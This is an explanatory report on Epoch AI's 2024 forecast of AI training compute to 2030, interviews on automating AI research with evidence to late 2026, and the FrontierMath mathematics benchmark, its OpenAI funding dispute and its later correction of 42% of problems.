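# Epoch AI in late 2024: the forecast of AI scaling to 2030 and the launch of FrontierMath

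## Epoch AI and its August 2024 forecast of AI training through 2030

Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures trends in artificial intelligence and uses them to make forecasts. Jaime Sevilla and several other researchers founded it in April 2022. Most of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a long interest in the risks of AI. The research charity Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it hosted Epoch legally and handled its administration.

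Much of Epoch's work concerns training compute. A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts little by little as the model works through text, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of that arithmetic, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. In the years before 2024, the training compute of the largest models grew about 4x a year, faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s (2x) or human genome sequencing grew around 2010 (3.3x). Forecasters wanted to know how long this growth could last because models with more training compute had fairly reliably been better, so knowing would help them predict what future AI could do.

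On 20 August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examines whether training compute can technically keep growing 4x a year for six more years. It mostly leaves aside whether companies would choose to pay for that growth. Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which in turn used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that produced rudimentary text. Epoch considered four possible constraints (electricity, chips, data and time), estimated how much of each a single developer could get by 2030, and calculated the largest training run each amount would support.

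### Power

The calculation starts from Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time. The run used about 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2024. Each H100 draws 700 watts. The servers and networking around it nearly double that, and cooling and other overheads add a fifth, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip. So 16,000 chips need 27 megawatts (MW).

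After six more years of growth at 4.1x a year, a training run would use 2e29 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as this one. Power would grow much less, for three reasons. Chips had been improving by 1.28x a year in arithmetic per watt, which makes 4x by 2030. Meta had used 16-bit numbers, and switching to 8-bit numbers should roughly double efficiency again. Runs had also been getting longer by 20% a year, so by 2030 they would last 3x as long and spread the same work over more days. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 MW is, with Epoch's rounding, 6 gigawatts (GW). All US data centres drew a little over 20 GW on average in 2024, and a very large aluminium smelter draws about 1 GW.

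The factor for longer runs is the least certain of the three. In separate work, Epoch AI found that longer training runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stopped getting longer. Without that factor of 3, the same 2e29 FLOP run would need about 17 GW.

Epoch estimated that US data centres had a capacity of around 40 GW, since they drew 20 GW and use something like 40% to 60% of their rated capacity on average. Forecasts from utilities and analysts suggested growth of roughly 15% a year, which would bring capacity to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary cloud and internet business, which had 37 GW, would grow 8% a year to about 60 GW. That would leave 30 GW for AI, ten times what it had at the end of 2023. Epoch guessed that the best-supplied developer (probably Google, judging by its stock of chips) would hold 33% of this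 and could put 80% of its share into one run. That is 26% of the AI total, or about 8 GW, which is more than the 6 GW that the run needs.

That margin is thin, and it comes from subtracting one large uncertain number from another. If ordinary data centre business grew 11% a year, the top of the range in the forecasts Epoch consulted, only about 21 GW would remain for AI. The largest run would get 5.5 GW of that, which is slightly too little. Epoch therefore gives a wide range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

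Epoch thought single campuses of 1 to 5 GW likely by 2030, so a run that needed 8 GW would probably have to link data centres in several regions. Each site would process its own part of a batch of data, and the sites would exchange results only when the batch was done. Around an 11,000 km loop of fibre, the speed of light in glass would delay each exchange by only about 110 milliseconds, which leaves time for 240 million exchanges in 300 days. The links would also need enormous bandwidth, but Epoch expected existing trends to provide enough for runs of at least 3e29 FLOP.

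Epoch calculated that new gas plants to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, so a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the plants. But extra spending can only partly shorten the delays. New transmission lines in the US take about ten years, and new plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. Epoch therefore assumed no supply beyond what utilities and independent analysts already forecast.

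### Chips, data and latency

Epoch counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power, so that one total can cover several generations of hardware. A run of 2e29 FLOP needs nearly 20 million H100-equivalents running for about six months. Projected Nvidia shipments for 2024 were 1.5 to 2 million H100s.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, could make the silicon for two million H100s with about 5% of a year's capacity on the relevant process. The shortages were in packaging, the step in which TSMC joins the processor to its memory, and in high-bandwidth memory, which had nearly sold out until 2026. TSMC planned to expand its packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and recent expansions had ranged from 30% to 100%. Epoch assumed that total chip production would grow within that same range, that new chips would improve by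 44% a year, and that several companies would share the output and use part of it to serve customers. On these assumptions, one developer could have 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. The middle estimate was 100 million, or 9e29 FLOP.

Data limits a training run less directly. A developer can train a huge model on little text, but this wastes compute. According to Chinchilla scaling, a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, developers use compute most efficiently when they increase model size and data together, at about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens requires C = 6 × N × D. Substituting N = D/20 gives C = 0.3 × D².

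Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, over thirty times the largest training set then known. Under the formula, that is enough for a training run of 7.5e28 FLOP. Epoch expected the web to grow by half by 2030, and 750 trillion tokens would support 1.7e29 FLOP, just short of the target. Images and video make up the difference. The internet holds perhaps ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video, which would add another 400 trillion tokens or so at 22 tokens per image or second. The figure of 22 is very uncertain, and Epoch thought anything from 2 to 290 was defensible. It was also unsure how much of the material is good enough to use and how many times a model can usefully train on the same data. Its estimate of the effective stock therefore ranged from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Because compute grows with the square of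 the data, this fifty-fold range becomes a several-thousandfold range in the size of the training run, from 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP.

Time is the fourth limit, and Epoch calls it the latency wall. A model learns from one batch of data at a time and must finish with it before starting the next, and inside each batch every layer of the model has to wait for the layer before it. A run therefore lasts at least

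time per layer × number of layers × number of batches.

The first term is only about 110 millionths of a second if all the chips sit in one server, and about 400 millionths across a very large cluster. But a bigger model has more layers and, by the Chinchilla rule, needs more data, so the product grows. Bigger batches would help by reducing the number of batches, but only up to a point. Each batch is a sample used to estimate the direction in which to move the parameters. Once the sample is large enough for a good estimate, doubling it doubles the computation and hardly improves the direction. GPT-4's batches reportedly reached 60 million tokens. Epoch assumed that the useful batch size grows with roughly the cube root of the model's size, and called this assumption speculative. It puts the limit at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, at least ten times the size of the run in question.

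### How the limits combine

The ranges come from a Monte Carlo simulation. For each uncertain input, Epoch's researchers chose a low, a middle and a high value (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) and fitted a distribution to them. The simulation then drew values at random and calculated the largest training run each combination would allow. Epoch gave growth in chip production and growth in power a correlation of 0.5, because the same investment drives both. It gave the rate of chip improvement and the length of training runs a correlation of −0.7, because developers have less reason to wait for better chips when chips improve slowly, so runs get longer. Each published range covers the middle 80% of outcomes. Some of the inputs are based on good data, but others are, in Epoch's own description, guesses and intuitions, and sampling does not make them more accurate.

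Power is the tightest constraint because its estimated range is the lowest. The headline figure of 2e29 is the midpoint of that range, 2e28 to 2e30, on a logarithmic scale, which suggests a fair chance of falling short. Epoch still considered the figure conservative because the model leaves out any emergency expansion of the US grid and any training run in another country. China, for instance, had installed over a terawatt of generating capacity in the previous decade. Chips are the next constraint, with a middle estimate more than four times the target. Epoch suspected that power would be easier to expand than chip production, because many firms can build a power station and very few can build an advanced chip factory.

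### Objections

Epoch left investment out of its forecast, though it is arguably the hardest part. It estimated that the chips for a 2e29 run would cost around $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long. It argued that the world pays about $60 trillion a year in wages, so an AI that could take over even a modest part of that work would justify spending trillions. That is fair, but the companies have to commit the money before they know whether the AI will be that good. So far they have kept committing it. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing 3x a year.

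A second omission has the opposite effect. Epoch counted no synthetic data, which is training material produced by AI models, and including it might remove the data limit altogether. The 2024 report roughly estimates that generating this data would double the total compute needed. Letting a model reason step by step takes about 10x more compute to run and improves its output about as much as 10x more training compute would. A developer could use that output to train a model ten times larger than the one that wrote it, and generating the data would take about as much compute as the training. Epoch left synthetic data out of the forecast because nobody had shown it working at scale in the main phase of training a leading model, and because models that learn too much from other models' output can deteriorate. The omission has little effect on the headline forecast, since data was not the tightest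 limit.

The objection that more compute may bring smaller gains is more serious, because it bears on why the forecast matters. The usual example is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blamed weaker algorithms at xAI, which would mean that scale is still valuable but not enough on its own. Epoch responds most fully in its 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, which argues that once models begin to make progress on a task, more compute tends to improve them predictably, and that the most important algorithms are those that put more compute to use. However, Epoch called this a key uncertainty and added that capabilities could improve faster than it predicted if compute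 is not the bottleneck.

### The record to late 2026

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch published in September 2025, largely confirmed the earlier forecast. On current trends, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. Measured from Grok 4, that is 5e29 FLOP, somewhat more than the 2e29 FLOP forecast a year earlier. Epoch was also less worried about data than before. Developers had begun to train models by rewarding good attempts at problems, which in effect turns compute into training data. Epoch's list of things that might break the trend included investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, on which it had interviewed researchers in 2024.

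Hardware has kept up with the 4x annual growth in training compute. Cottier (2026) found in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 opened. That is 3.3x a year, which almost exactly matches the 4x trend if training runs also lengthen by 20% a year. Sites of Amazon and Anthropic, of Microsoft, and of Meta have each held the record. In November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

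Chip production has also stayed within the forecast range. The forecast had the number of chips growing 30% to 100% a year and the computing power of each chip growing 44% a year, which implies that the total computing power of new chips grows between 1.9x and 2.9x a year. It has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, which equals the highest projection for all H100 shipments in 2024.

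Because 2.5x is still less than 4x, training runs can outgrow the world's supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch estimated that a leading run in 2025 used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasted, and that capacity was growing 2.3x a year. If runs grow 4x a year and keep getting longer, that share would reach about 16% by 2030. If they stop getting longer, it would reach about 40%, well above the 26% that the 2024 model allowed. Companies face the same limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they had room to grow faster than the total, but Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that they may use up much of this room within a few years.

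Training runs are harder to track because most developers keep the figures secret. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. That was well above the trend of 4x growth per year, which had reached about 1.6e26 FLOP a year after Llama 3.1. By late 2026 the trend had reached roughly 1e27 FLOP, twice Grok 4's compute.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published a curve showing how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The same statement said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of what the trend implies for the largest runs (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). The forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's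 Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, though compute remained an important foundation (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*).

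None of this shows that a run of 2e29 FLOP is infeasible. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year while most of its released models stayed small, so the money was evidently going to things other than training those models. Some of it pays for serving users. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that the large companies also use a lot of compute on experiments to find better training recipes. The disclosure does weaken the case for inferring capability from compute. A forecaster who in 2024 expected the best models of 2026 to need 1e27 FLOP would have been wrong about several of them.

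The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 1e26 FLOP. Nesov guessed that the training run Anthropic has put off until January 2027 will take about 1.5e27 FLOP, compared with the 1.3e27 that the 4x trend gives for that month.

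## What eight researchers said about automating AI research

Researchers develop the better algorithms that McCandlish credited with much of Anthropic's recent progress. If AI systems could do this work, they would help build better AI systems, which could do it better still, and progress might speed up greatly. Forecasters call the extreme version of this an intelligence explosion. In a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, more than half of the AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all of their tasks by 2044. But individual answers ranged from a few years to centuries, and the results varied with the wording of the questions.

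In *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, looked for the reasons behind such answers. He interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and how much of it AI might take over. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, funded the study, and Epoch published it on 27 August, a week after the scaling forecast.

### The interviews

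Owen invited people who had published at leading conferences or had similar experience, and found them through recent papers, professional contacts and referrals. Three worked at a large industry lab or had recently left one, two worked on open-source projects, one worked at a start-up, and two were graduate students. Four of the eight had experience developing leading large language models.

Each interview lasted an hour, and Owen had a list of core questions but could follow up on the answers. Participants described a typical day and said which of their tasks AI might take over within five years. They then judged two tasks that other researchers were developing as tests for AI systems. Owen labelled passages that made the same point, first going question by question, then returning to the answers to add what people had said in follow-ups, and grouped the labels into broader themes. The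 report identifies the participants only as P1 to P8.

### Where the time goes

Owen describes research as a loop in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment to test it, runs the experiment and analyses the results, which suggest the next hypothesis. Most of the programming is part of designing the experiment, when the researcher writes a first version, makes it efficient and removes the bugs. Debugging involves smaller loops of the same kind, because it also takes hypotheses and experiments. P3 expected to need about five rounds of debugging to get one fairly complex training method to work.

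Six participants stressed how much planning and ideas matter, since a badly chosen topic can waste the whole project. But their accounts suggest that this thinking takes little time of its own, whereas all eight described coding and debugging as time-consuming. P3 estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time. Running experiments is hardly a separate task for people who work with small models, but it can be a big one on a large cluster. P4 kept a spreadsheet of planned training jobs, and P5 had to keep jobs running when hardware failed.

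An AI that never had a good research idea could therefore still save researchers a lot of time.

### Predictions for the next five years

Two participants were extremely optimistic and expected AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to write code and run experiments from a researcher's description in plain language. P7 imagined a huge model that would manage the code and perhaps the next training run. Judging by how these two said they spent their time, such systems could automate half or more of their work.

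Four were somewhat optimistic and expected coding assistants to keep getting better, but to fully automate few tasks. The remaining two were pessimistic and expected AI to help with routine programming but not much with research. P1, one of the pessimists, called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% "pretty optimistic". Most participants stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions.

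They disagreed much more about timing than about what makes the work hard to automate. Owen grouped the difficulties into five:

| Obstacle | Example from the interviews | Participants who raised it | Of these, how many expected large improvement in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | An agent reports that a new method failed. Is the method bad, or did the agent make a mistake? | 4 | 2 |
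| Open-ended planning | A model scores 75% and has to reach 80%, and the agent must work out how | 4 | 2 |
| Long-context reasoning | A model accepts an entire codebase as input but cannot make good use of it | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | Designing chip code that suits both the hardware and the needs of deep learning | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | Inventing training methods that work only at very large scale, where there are few examples to learn from | 2 | 0 |

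Even an AI that is usually right could be too unreliable to help, because somebody has to check its work, and checking can take as long as doing it. Deep reasoning and novelty matter most for forming hypotheses and interpreting results. Only two researchers raised deep reasoning and only two raised novelty, and none of them expected large improvement.

### Two test tasks

One task Owen showed the participants was to implement sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. It usually compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Sparse attention skips most of these comparisons. The AI system receives a trained model and its code, and must replace the attention with a sparse version, train the model a little further and measure how well it performs.

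Five of the eight thought that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments like this would greatly speed up research. P4 had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention and estimated that such an AI would automate 60% of P4's working time.

The other task was to fix an error in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. A CUDA program can put operations into several queues, called streams, which run at the same time. If an operation in one stream reads a number before another stream has finished writing it, the result is wrong, and the fault may appear only on some runs. Six of the eight thought that an AI able to debug errors like this would meaningfully speed up research. P5 added that such an AI wouldn't have to fix the hardest bugs to be useful.

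P8 was unconvinced by either task. P8 said that implementing sparse attention was not that complicated and that automating it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". In debugging, P8 wanted help with the much harder cases in which no error appears but the results are wrong. P8 also thought that researchers need to write new code themselves, because they then know every decision in it and can trace later problems back to those decisions. That is a good reason to write unprecedented code by hand, but a much weaker one in the case of P4's month of reimplementing methods from published papers.

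Asked how they would detect AI speeding up AI research, five participants suggested measuring how much more researchers get done with AI tools, instead of testing agents that work alone. This fits their forecasts, since most of them expected better tools. P1, though a pessimist, saw a reason to test agents too: an assistant that still needs a human can add perhaps 50%, but an AI that replaces the human could cause a sudden acceleration.

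METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the kind the five had in mind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Since everyone had an AI model, this measures only the gain from using a better one.

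### From hours saved to faster progress

Eight interviews can show why people hold their views, but they are poor evidence of how common each view is, especially when some of the interviewees are professional contacts. The estimates of time saved are also rough guesses. Owen suggested recording researchers' screens to measure how they spend their time, which would be useful because self-reports can be unreliable. METR (2026) judged the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

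Even accurate estimates of hours would not directly give the speed of progress. If AI did 60% of P4's work instantly, the other 40% would take as long as before, so P4 could finish projects at most 2.5x as fast. Experiments might lower that limit further, since they need chips and writing the code faster does not shorten a training run. Three participants thought that compute could hold automation back. The agents might need a lot of it, and labs might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models.

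### The predictions in 2026

The five years run to August 2029, so less than half of them had passed by December 2026. All eight researchers expected engineering to be automated before idea generation, and that has held up well so far.

A year after Owen's study, researchers still expected automation to happen in the same order. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a path on which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually works more independently. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad, since AI can easily produce plenty of both. Compute came up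 as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Ten of the 25 were recruited through professional contacts or recommendations, so the sample shares some of the weakness of Owen's.

Tests of the models also support this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs. The best models can now complete tasks of about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The models do worse when software cannot check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR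 asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when software can check for it.

Success on such tests also overstates what AI can do in a company's daily research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

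It is harder to say which of Owen's three groups was right about the extent of automation, but Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) makes the question more precise. It divides the work into six categories and over sixty tasks, such as watching training runs for problems, and rates how far AI automates each one. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it assists while a human does most of the work. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a human supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch's staff assigned the ratings and called them quite subjective. In these terms, the four somewhat optimistic participants expected mostly 2s and perhaps some 3s by 2029, and the two extreme optimists expected 4s for engineering.

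Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That could describe anything from a 2 to a 4, since P7 also expected humans to keep telling the model what to do. The same report found no significant speed-up in the lab's AI progress, which favours the pessimists. That finding is hard to reconcile with a statement on 29 November by the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)).

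The evidence from Anthropic counts more strongly against the pessimists. METR, which had unusual access to the company's internal data, estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this.

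If the estimate is right, AI must be saving Anthropic's researchers far more than half their time. Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2x to 3x requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raised that figure to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. By the same formula, if every researcher got the 2.5x that P4's estimate allows, algorithms would improve only about 1.6x as fast.

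Anthropic staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12x, close to Cotra's figure, but this is another self-report, a kind of evidence METR had found unreliable. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress would rule out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though compute could still become a bottleneck as AI does more of the work.

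## The FrontierMath benchmark, its launch and its later corrections

METR's tests suggest that AI models do best at research tasks when software can check the answer. Mathematics has many such tasks, so it is convenient for measuring AI. By late 2024, the usual mathematics benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with fixed scoring rules) had become too easy. The best models scored over 90% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Once all the leading models score that high, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart, a problem they call saturation.

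On 8 November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of original problems that Epoch developed with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields Medal winners and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading school competition. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one problem.

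### What the problems ask

Every problem had to be new and unpublished, because a model might otherwise have seen the solution in its training data. It also needed a definite answer, such as a whole number or a matrix, that a script could check. The chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics had to be less than 1%, so the answers tend to be very large numbers or complicated objects. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for errors, ambiguity and difficulty.

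In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) gives a public sample problem by the number theorist Ken Ono. The problem defines two functions, F and G, one as an infinite sum and the other as an infinite product. The solver must first find the smallest prime that meets four conditions. One condition is that the number system built from the square root of minus that prime must have a class number that is a prime of at least 5. The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails in that system. The required prime is 227, with class number 5.

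Next, the solver needs the limit α of

F − G + F/G − G/F

as the input approaches 227/20 from above in the complex plane. Both functions grow without bound there, so simply plugging in the number fails. But F is one of Ramanujan's mock theta functions, and a solver who knows the theory can show that F − G approaches a finite value while the other two terms cancel. Finally, the solver takes the simplest polynomial P that has α as a root and calculates

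Ω = (P(227) + P(5))⁴ / d,

where d is the degree of the smallest number system that contains all the roots of P. The result is a whole number of some seventy digits. This last step seems to be there mainly to make the answer hard to guess.

Checking the answer requires no number theory. The model can reason and run Python code within its token limit, then submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A script runs the function and compares the result with the stored answer. A match earns one point and anything else earns zero, regardless of the reasoning. Automatic grading makes a benchmark of hundreds of problems practical. First Proof, a test of written proofs that people have to check, has only ten problems per batch.

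### The launch results

Epoch tested six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. None solved more than 2% of the problems, even though they had plenty of time to reason and could run code to test possible solutions.

Two Fields medallists looked at some of the problems before the launch. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging" and thought that, in the near term, anyone without an expert in the field could solve them only by combining a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, with AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw and put them at a different level from Olympiad problems. However, both were shown research-level problems, and much of the benchmark is easier. Epoch now sorts the problems into tiers, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging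 from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student. Epoch later added a research-level Tier 4, and thirty mathematicians, including Yang-Hui He, met in Berkeley in May 2025 to write problems for it.

### Who paid for it

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see all the problem statements and the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the scores, but it cannot share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

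The agreement also barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch but got it only shortly before 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its model o3. OpenAI said that o3 had solved a little over 25% of FrontierMath, up from the previous 2%. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the solutions.

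In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had contributed problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. The contract explains why Epoch did not tell the public, but it is a weaker excuse for not telling the contributors. Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying, but it had told only some of them.

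People also suspected that OpenAI had an unfair advantage. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the model's score would mean very little. Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. In a statement quoted by forum user bruce, OpenAI said it had not trained on any data derived from FrontierMath and had not used the benchmark to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

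That second assurance matters because a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by testing many versions of a model on the problems and keeping the best one. Other developers could not do this with FrontierMath, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether OpenAI had. Epoch's safeguard was the holdout set, which was still unfinished in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on that set.

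In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. OpenAI said that it had tuned this version for speed. There had already been a similar gap with a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software. The gap is poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the solutions, because a model that had memorised them would probably have done well in both tests.

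Later comparisons with the holdout problems are more informative. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant. These results make a large advantage from memorised solutions unlikely, but a small one could easily be missed. Epoch withheld only 53 solutions in Tiers 1 to 3, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 percentage points there.

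### Errors in 42% of the problems

At the launch, Epoch reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. It compared this to the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled images. The true rate was much higher. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would now check them thoroughly. On 12 June it released a corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes:

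| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Reviewers may have missed so many errors because properly checking one of these problems could take as long as solving it.

When the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no point. Weak models lose little, since they would have failed anyway, but strong models can lose a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the corrected one, according to Digital Applied (2026). Removing bad problems explains only a small part of that rise. The old score corresponds to 17 of Epoch's 48 private problems, and 17 of the 41 that remain would be 41%. To reach 72.5%, GPT-5.5 needed about 13 more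 correct answers, which is roughly the number of problems Epoch had corrected.

The launch result holds up well despite these errors. Even if 42% of the launch problems were faulty and no model could score on any of them, a score of 2% overall would mean only about 3.5% on the sound ones. Epoch's later estimates of what models could not do are more doubtful. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models on Tiers 1 to 3, found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and concluded that less than 70% were within reach of the models of the time. Epoch later corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the same share that no model had solved. These need not be the same problems, since some errors may not have affected the answer, but many of the problems that seemed out of reach probably had wrong answers on file.

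The corrections raised scores across the board but left the order of the models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Earlier comparisons between models were therefore mostly sound, although the original scores underestimated how good the models were at mathematics.

### What a correct answer shows

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September 2026 the model solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4, or 97.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol 83%. Privileged access cannot explain much of these results. Epoch had withheld 20 of the original Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, and since Astra missed only one problem, it must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems that remain in the corrected set. Anthropic had no access to any of the private problems.

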